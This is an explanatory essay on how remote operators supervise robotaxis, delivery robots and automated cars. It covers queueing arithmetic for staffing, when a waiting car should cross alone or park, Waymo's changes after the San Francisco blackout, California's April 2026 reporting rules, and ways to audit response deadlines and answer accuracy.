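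Waymo tried this when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, 2026. It said it had reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It is hard to say how much the smaller fleet helped without knowing how many cars Waymo had withdrawn. The pause also left riders without robotaxis in heavy rain.

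### Cars that make room for each other

Sometimes a robot can gain almost no time by changing what it does. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) studied whether other automated cars could make remote help unnecessary for automated cars merging onto a highway.

In their model, a remote supervisor must take control of a merging car if both it and a vehicle on the highway could reach the merge point within a few seconds. The farthest a vehicle could travel in *t* seconds is

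distance = speed × *t* + ½ × maximum acceleration × *t*²

Hickert and colleagues set *t* at 5 to 8 seconds, based on how long people needed to take over a vehicle safely in earlier research. They assumed that a merge occupies a supervisor for 15 to 60 seconds on average. No car can wait for help, so a merge goes unsupervised if every supervisor is busy when it begins. Let *a* again be requests per minute times minutes per request, and let *c* be the number of supervisors. Then

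share unsupervised = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!)

They compared three kinds of automated car on the highway:

- An unconnected car shares no information with the merging car, so the calculation has to allow for the farthest it could travel.
- A connected car shares its planned path, so the calculation only has to allow for where it will actually be.
- A cooperative car also changes speed to leave a gap. If it slows down, it holds back the human drivers behind it.

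With 30% of vehicles automated, a team that could supervise just over 90% of risky merges without cooperation could supervise 99.9999% with it. As the proportion of automated cars rises, more of them need to merge, but more also make room, so each supervisor can look after more cars.

The share of merges that go unsupervised can fall much faster than the number of requests. In one scenario with 16 vehicles on a circular highway, five cooperative cars cut the chance that a given human driver triggers a request by 48%. Suppose there are 25 supervisors and enough requests to keep 20 busy. By the formula, about 5% of merges go unsupervised, and halving the number of requests lowers that to about 0.003%.

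These results come from calculations, not road tests. The model assumes a single lane, free-flowing traffic and cooperative cars that can control their paths perfectly. Hickert and colleagues left the effect on other traffic to future work, although a car that slows to make room delays the cars behind it.

The results also depend on supervisors taking over within 5 to 8 seconds. The volunteers in Nick and colleagues' study needed about 30 seconds to answer a request, though their tasks were different. A car that starts at 25 meters per second and gains 1 meter per second every second could cover 232 meters in 8 seconds and 700 meters in 20. So if supervisors needed 20 seconds, vehicles three times as far away could trigger requests.

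Hickert and colleagues also estimate that one supervisor could cover 18 to 66 cars even if every merge needed supervision. Their own arithmetic gives 18 for cars on highways and 52 when it includes driving on other roads. Both figures assume that merges come one after another without gaps or overlaps, which is also a problem with fan-out.

### Going ahead without an answer

A robot with no good place to wait may do better to proceed without an operator's help. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, compare the options by how good each decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and how much harm waiting does. They also account for the drawbacks of gaining more time, for example by postponing a meeting.

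Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a dark traffic signal. Crossing without an answer adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm valued at 1,000, so the expected loss is 1. Waiting at the intersection adds a loss of 0.5 a minute. The car could also park nearby, with a loss of 0.3 for the detour and 0.05 a minute after that.

| Expected wait | Cost of waiting at the intersection | Cost of crossing alone | Cost of parking to wait |
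|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 | 1 | 0.55 |

If the car can't park, waiting is better than crossing alone when the delay is one minute and worse when it is five, so the best fallback depends on the current queue. With six operators who each handle one request a minute, a car with 12 requests ahead of it will wait about two minutes, the point at which the two options are equally good. To choose well, the car needs an estimate of the wait from the center. Parking, when possible, is the best option in every row, so giving cars somewhere to park may be more useful than refining the choice between waiting and crossing alone.

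Whether the car should stay depends on how much longer it will wait, not on how long it has already waited. If it has waited four minutes and will get an answer in one more, it should stay, because the penalty for that last minute is only 0.5. A three-minute limit would have sent it across too soon.

Scerri and colleagues had trouble with such a limit in an office program that managed researchers' meetings. At first the program waited indefinitely for its user to answer, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act alone after five minutes, and it wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Another copy of the program postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Its replacement planned several steps ahead, so it could choose one longer postponement instead. The researchers report that this version made sensible decisions over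 several months of use.

A robot can also estimate how likely it is to get help. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot lowers its estimate of a person's willingness to help when that person refuses, in one example to 5% after two refusals in a row. The robot then takes on more steps itself, even though it often fails at some of them. This makes sense if it can retry a failed step, but a car that makes a mistake at a crossing may not be able to try again.

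### Waymo's change after the blackout

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo changed its cars to rely less on remote answers. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that the problems were partly due to the system's caution at dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale." A software update gives the cars information about local power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively."

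Waymo does not explain in that post why this information helps. Presumably, when a single signal looks dark, the car's cameras may have missed a light that is on. A power outage in the neighborhood makes it much more likely that the signal really is dark. If this explanation is right, the update reduces both the number of requests and the risk of crossing alone. If it halved the added risk in the example to 1 in 2,000, the break-even wait would fall from two minutes to one.

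But information about the power cut doesn't let the car predict what other drivers will do at the intersection. The reference to scale is also about how many requests the company has to answer, not how dangerous each crossing is.

### Objections to the comparison

Some people would refuse to weigh a small chance of killing someone against minutes of delay, especially when the person at risk is a pedestrian who gains nothing from the faster trip. The example's risk of 1 in 1,000 would certainly be intolerable on real streets. If Waymo's cars had skipped a check at 700 of their 7,000 dark-signal crossings during the blackout, with that added risk each time, the expected number of serious harms would have been 0.7 in one day.

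But waiting can also cause severe harm, as it could have for the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout. So even a company that refuses to trade safety against delay shouldn't always make the car wait. It could instead set a maximum risk and compare costs only among the options within that limit. With a maximum of 1 in 100,000, the car in the example could not cross alone however long the queue was, and the company would have to find it somewhere safe to wait.

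The probabilities are also poorly known, and how long the car should wait depends heavily on them. If the added risk is 1 in 10,000, the car should wait only up to 12 seconds before crossing, but if it is 1 in 100, the car should wait up to 20 minutes. It would take about 3,000 crossings without harm to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million.

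Even that many crossings might not include the situation that matters. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to more cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The conditions that cause long queues can also make crossing more dangerous. If a blackout raises the added risk to 3 in 1,000, crossing without help has an expected loss of 3, and even a five-minute wait is better.

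Finally, a company saves money when its cars request help less often, while other road users bear much of the risk. Lawsuits and recalls give it some reason to be careful, but it saves on staff immediately, and a rare kind of crash may not happen for months. Records of past requests would help outsiders judge whether a change like Waymo's was safe. Dropping the checks would probably add little risk if remote agents had confirmed the car's own plan in all of 10,000 checks, but it would add a lot if they had prevented 50 dangerous crossings.

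## Checking the response deadline in tests, records and rules

Records of past requests can also show whether a company has set its response deadlines sensibly and whether its operators meet them. An assessor, such as a city official or the safety manager of a warehouse that is buying robots, should ask for:

- a description of what the robot does while it waits in each situation it is likely to meet, with a response deadline for each and the reasoning behind it
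- the response time of every request, not only the average
- the share of answers that came after the deadline, counted separately for each situation
- what happened each time an answer came late
- the results of drills in which no operator was available

The invented records below cover 1,000 requests to a center for delivery robots.

| Where the robot waited | Requests | Response deadline | Average response time | Longest response time | Late answers |
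|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge of a wide sidewalk | 900 | 20 min | 25 s | 4 min | 0 |
| In a traffic lane | 90 | 90 s | 50 s | 5 min | 9 |
| On tram tracks | 10 | 60 s | 55 s | 2 min 50 s | 3 |
| All requests | 1,000 | | 28 s | 5 min | 12 |

Three of the ten robots on tram tracks waited too long, even though 98.8% of all answers came in time and the overall average of 28 seconds is shorter than every deadline. Robots on sidewalks made 90% of the requests, so the overall figures show almost nothing about the robots in the most danger. Ten requests are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true share of late answers on tram tracks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

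The assessor also needs to know which robots the company includes when it calculates the average wait. Suppose 900 of 1,000 robots solve their own problem after 5 seconds, and the other 100 wait two minutes for a person. If the company includes all 1,000, the average wait is 16.5 seconds, although every robot that needed a person waited two minutes. A robot that doesn't recognize its problem won't appear in these records. To find such cases, the assessor has to compare the company's records with police calls, complaints and towing records.

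What happens while robots wait can show whether the deadline is right. If robots often wait three minutes in traffic lanes and nothing happens, the 90-second deadline may be too strict, or the company may have been lucky. If a car hits a robot 40 seconds into its wait, before the operator is late, the deadline is probably too long.

### Drills without operators

Aurora claims that its trucks stay safe if a remote specialist fails to respond. A company can test a claim like this by deliberately withholding the response. On a closed course, with someone nearby who can end the test, the robot requests help and gets no answer until the response deadline has passed. The tests should include bad conditions, such as a delivery robot on a wet slope or a humanoid that is holding a box and is low on charge.

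A single successful test proves little, but if a robot passes 59 in a row, the assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time in those conditions. Showing that failures are much rarer would also require simulations.

Another drill tests the center by having, for example, three of nine operators leave their desks in the busiest hour without warning the shift manager. With real robots on the street, this could create a queue that the remaining operators can't clear, so the operators should work on simulated requests. The assessor can see how quickly the queue grows, who decides to take robots out of service, and how long that person takes to decide.

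Short contact checks are useful too, but they can miss a silence shorter than the interval between them. The half-hourly checks that Washington National began after its controller fell asleep could have missed his 24 minutes of silence.

California requires driverless-car companies to describe how they test their plans for responding to incidents. The state's DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples, but does not specifically ask for a drill with operators missing. A tabletop exercise might reveal that nobody knows who can suspend the service, but it can't show how long a robot's battery lasts.

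### The latency figures from Markey's inquiry

Outsiders have obtained few of the records an assessor would need. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies the senator questioned would say how often operators help their vehicles, but five provided latency figures.

| Company | Average one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
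| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 to the vehicle | not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | not listed |
| Waymo | 150 for US operators, 250 for those overseas | not listed |
| Zoox | not listed | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not provided | not provided |

Because of these delays, the operator sees an out-of-date picture. At Motional, a picture and the reply to it spend 380 milliseconds in transit, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 5 meters. The delay hardly matters once the car has stopped to wait.

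You can learn little about the queue from latency, because a signal travels just as fast when every operator is busy as when all are free. In the earlier example with 240 robots and six operators, requests wait about 9 seconds on average. If one operator goes home, the average wait rises to 33 seconds, but the latency doesn't change. The extra wait is about a hundred times Waymo's overseas latency. Markey's office concludes that response times vary significantly between the companies, but the figures it lists are latencies.

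The number of requests would be more useful, but an assessor also needs the handling times, preferably for each hour of the day, because a quiet night can offset a bad evening in a daily average. If a fleet makes 1,000 requests an hour and each takes 20 seconds, between five and six operators are busy on average. If each takes two minutes, about 33 are busy.

### California's rules of April 2026

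California now requires companies to give its regulator some of this information. The state adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Since July 1, companies have had to staff a phone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing near a car must also be able to reach someone through a voice link within 30 seconds. The person who answers has to know what is going on around the vehicle, so answering quickly and then putting the caller on hold would not be enough. The limit applies to every call, whereas Victoria's target for ambulance calls covers only 90% of them. Once someone picks up, the rules set no deadline for moving the car.

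The 30-second limit applies to officials' calls, and the rules set no maximum wait for requests from the vehicles. A short-staffed company could therefore meet the limit by moving people from the vehicles' queue to the phone line. In the example with 240 robots, moving one of the six operators to the phones would lengthen the robots' average wait as much as sending that person home.

The rules don't set a staffing ratio, but companies have to describe how they assign requests and decide how many remote assistants they need at a given time. They may assign a request only to an assistant trained and certified for that type. This should reduce mistakes, but it can lengthen the queue because fewer assistants can take each request. If the 240 robots' requests were split evenly between two types and each operator could handle only one, the center would need 12 operators instead of nine to meet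 the one-minute target.

Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department chose this wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond state law. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction. The DMV's press release says that cars inside the area must leave, but the rules set no deadline for them to be out. The car most likely to block a fire crew may be one that can't determine how to leave, and instructing it to leave won't solve that problem.

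The two-minute limit covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The underlying state law, as reproduced by FindLaw, exempts heavier commercial trucks from some of its requirements. The department's rules still require truck companies to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds.

Companies must also describe how a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition and what their staff do once it has. The description must cover stops made by the software, stops ordered by a remote person, lost or poor connections, and hardware and software failures. For commercial services, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to explain how a car whose driving system fails will stop safely, moving away from traffic where practicable. Companies do not have to state how long the vehicle can safely stay where it stops, so they could meet all these requirements without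 giving a response deadline.

### What the immobilization reports will show

The most useful new record is probably the report on immobilizations. An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it in person or remotely. Companies report immobilizations monthly for test vehicles and quarterly for commercial ones.

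For each immobilization, the company reports the time and place, the road's speed limit and how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle. It also reports what it tried first and how the vehicle was eventually removed. It must state whether the vehicle:

- blocked an emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station
- interfered with the scene of an emergency
- stopped on rail tracks
- was one of several from the same company that blocked a lane at the same time within 50 meters of each other

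An analyst could use these answers to find the situations with the shortest deadlines and to look for signs that waiting cars block each other. Companies must also report their mileage, so the analyst could compare immobilizations per million miles.

However, the definition leaves out most long waits. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives on after a remote assistant's advice doesn't count, because nobody has retrieved or driven it. Of the 1,593 long stops Waymo counted on the day of the blackout, at most about 64 would have met the definition, because the other cars drove on by themselves. The reporting rules also list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way of removing a vehicle. That doesn't fit the definition well, so companies may apply it differently.

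The duration includes all the time the car was stopped before a person drove it. A 20-minute immobilization could mean that the car spent 19 minutes in the queue for an operator, or that an operator answered in one minute and the car then waited 19 minutes for a crew. Reducing the queue takes more operators, while reducing the wait for a crew takes more crews or a better place to stop. Companies can ask the department to keep business information confidential, so outsiders may not see all the details.

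The department can act on what it learns by cutting the number of vehicles a company may run in an area. This lowers the number of vehicles per operator without the state choosing a ratio.

### Rules in other places

Germany's Road Traffic Act relies mainly on the driverless vehicle itself, which must be able to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights when it reaches the limits of its software or loses its radio link. A "technical supervisor" can approve maneuvers or deactivate the vehicle remotely. The vehicle must alert the supervisor early enough to leave time for a response, but the Act sets no figure for this deadline. Once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact any passengers immediately.

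Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the ship researchers' comparison of two times, but only if the person taking over is inside the vehicle. When the car signals that person to take control, it must give them enough time to do so, drive safely in the meantime and remain safe if they don't respond. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the act provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems, and leaves the details to later regulations.

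The standard US rules for small drones prevent drones from queuing for a pilot's attention by allowing each pilot only one at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. EU product rules for several classes of small drone focus on the fallback, requiring a drone that loses its link to have a predictable way to regain it or, if that fails, to end the flight with less danger to people on the ground and other aircraft.

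The International Maritime Organization adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary for now. Drafts kept a human master responsible for the ship, however automated it was. They also called for a preplanned fallback state for when the ship could no longer operate within its approved limits. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial walking robots, was still a draft in June.

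All of these rules deal with the fallback or with who is responsible, but none sets a general time limit for the wait. That is reasonable, because a wait that is safe for a ship in open water could be disastrous for a car on a railway crossing. A company therefore has to work out its own deadlines, and an assessor has to check them.

### Fast answers can be wrong

A remote assistant can also meet the deadline but give the wrong answer, as apparently happened in the Austin school bus case. The Waymo car passed the bus while it was loading students at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Reyes Law, a law firm, writes that the car stopped, sent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and drove on after the assistant answered "No." The investigators' findings are preliminary.

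If that account is right, the car's fallback was working. The car had stopped for the bus and could have waited until the children were aboard, so it had little need for a quick answer. A center that checked only for late answers would have counted this answer as a success.

Markey's office suggested that high latency may have given the assistant an outdated picture. But the longest latency in its report is half a second, which would explain the mistake only if the bus's signals had come on almost at the moment the assistant made it. All seven companies had assured the office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. German law requires a vehicle to check the supervisor's maneuver and refuse it if it would endanger people.

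An assessor can measure accuracy by adding recorded scenes with known correct answers to the operators' training queue. Even if operators get only one answer in 1,000 wrong, a center that handles 100,000 requests a week for a large fleet will give 100 wrong answers a week. Most may be harmless, so the assessor should separately count those that would send a car past a school bus or onto a railway crossing.

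For those questions, a company could require a second assistant to confirm the answer. If 2% of requests needed this and the second assistant took as long as the first, the workload would rise by only 2%. Those cars would wait longer, but that is usually acceptable for a car that has already stopped for a school bus.

Software may also cause such violations. On November 9, 2026, federal regulators began examining whether a software update had fixed how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. An assessor should repeat the tests after a fix and keep checking new incidents, because finishing an update doesn't prove that it worked.
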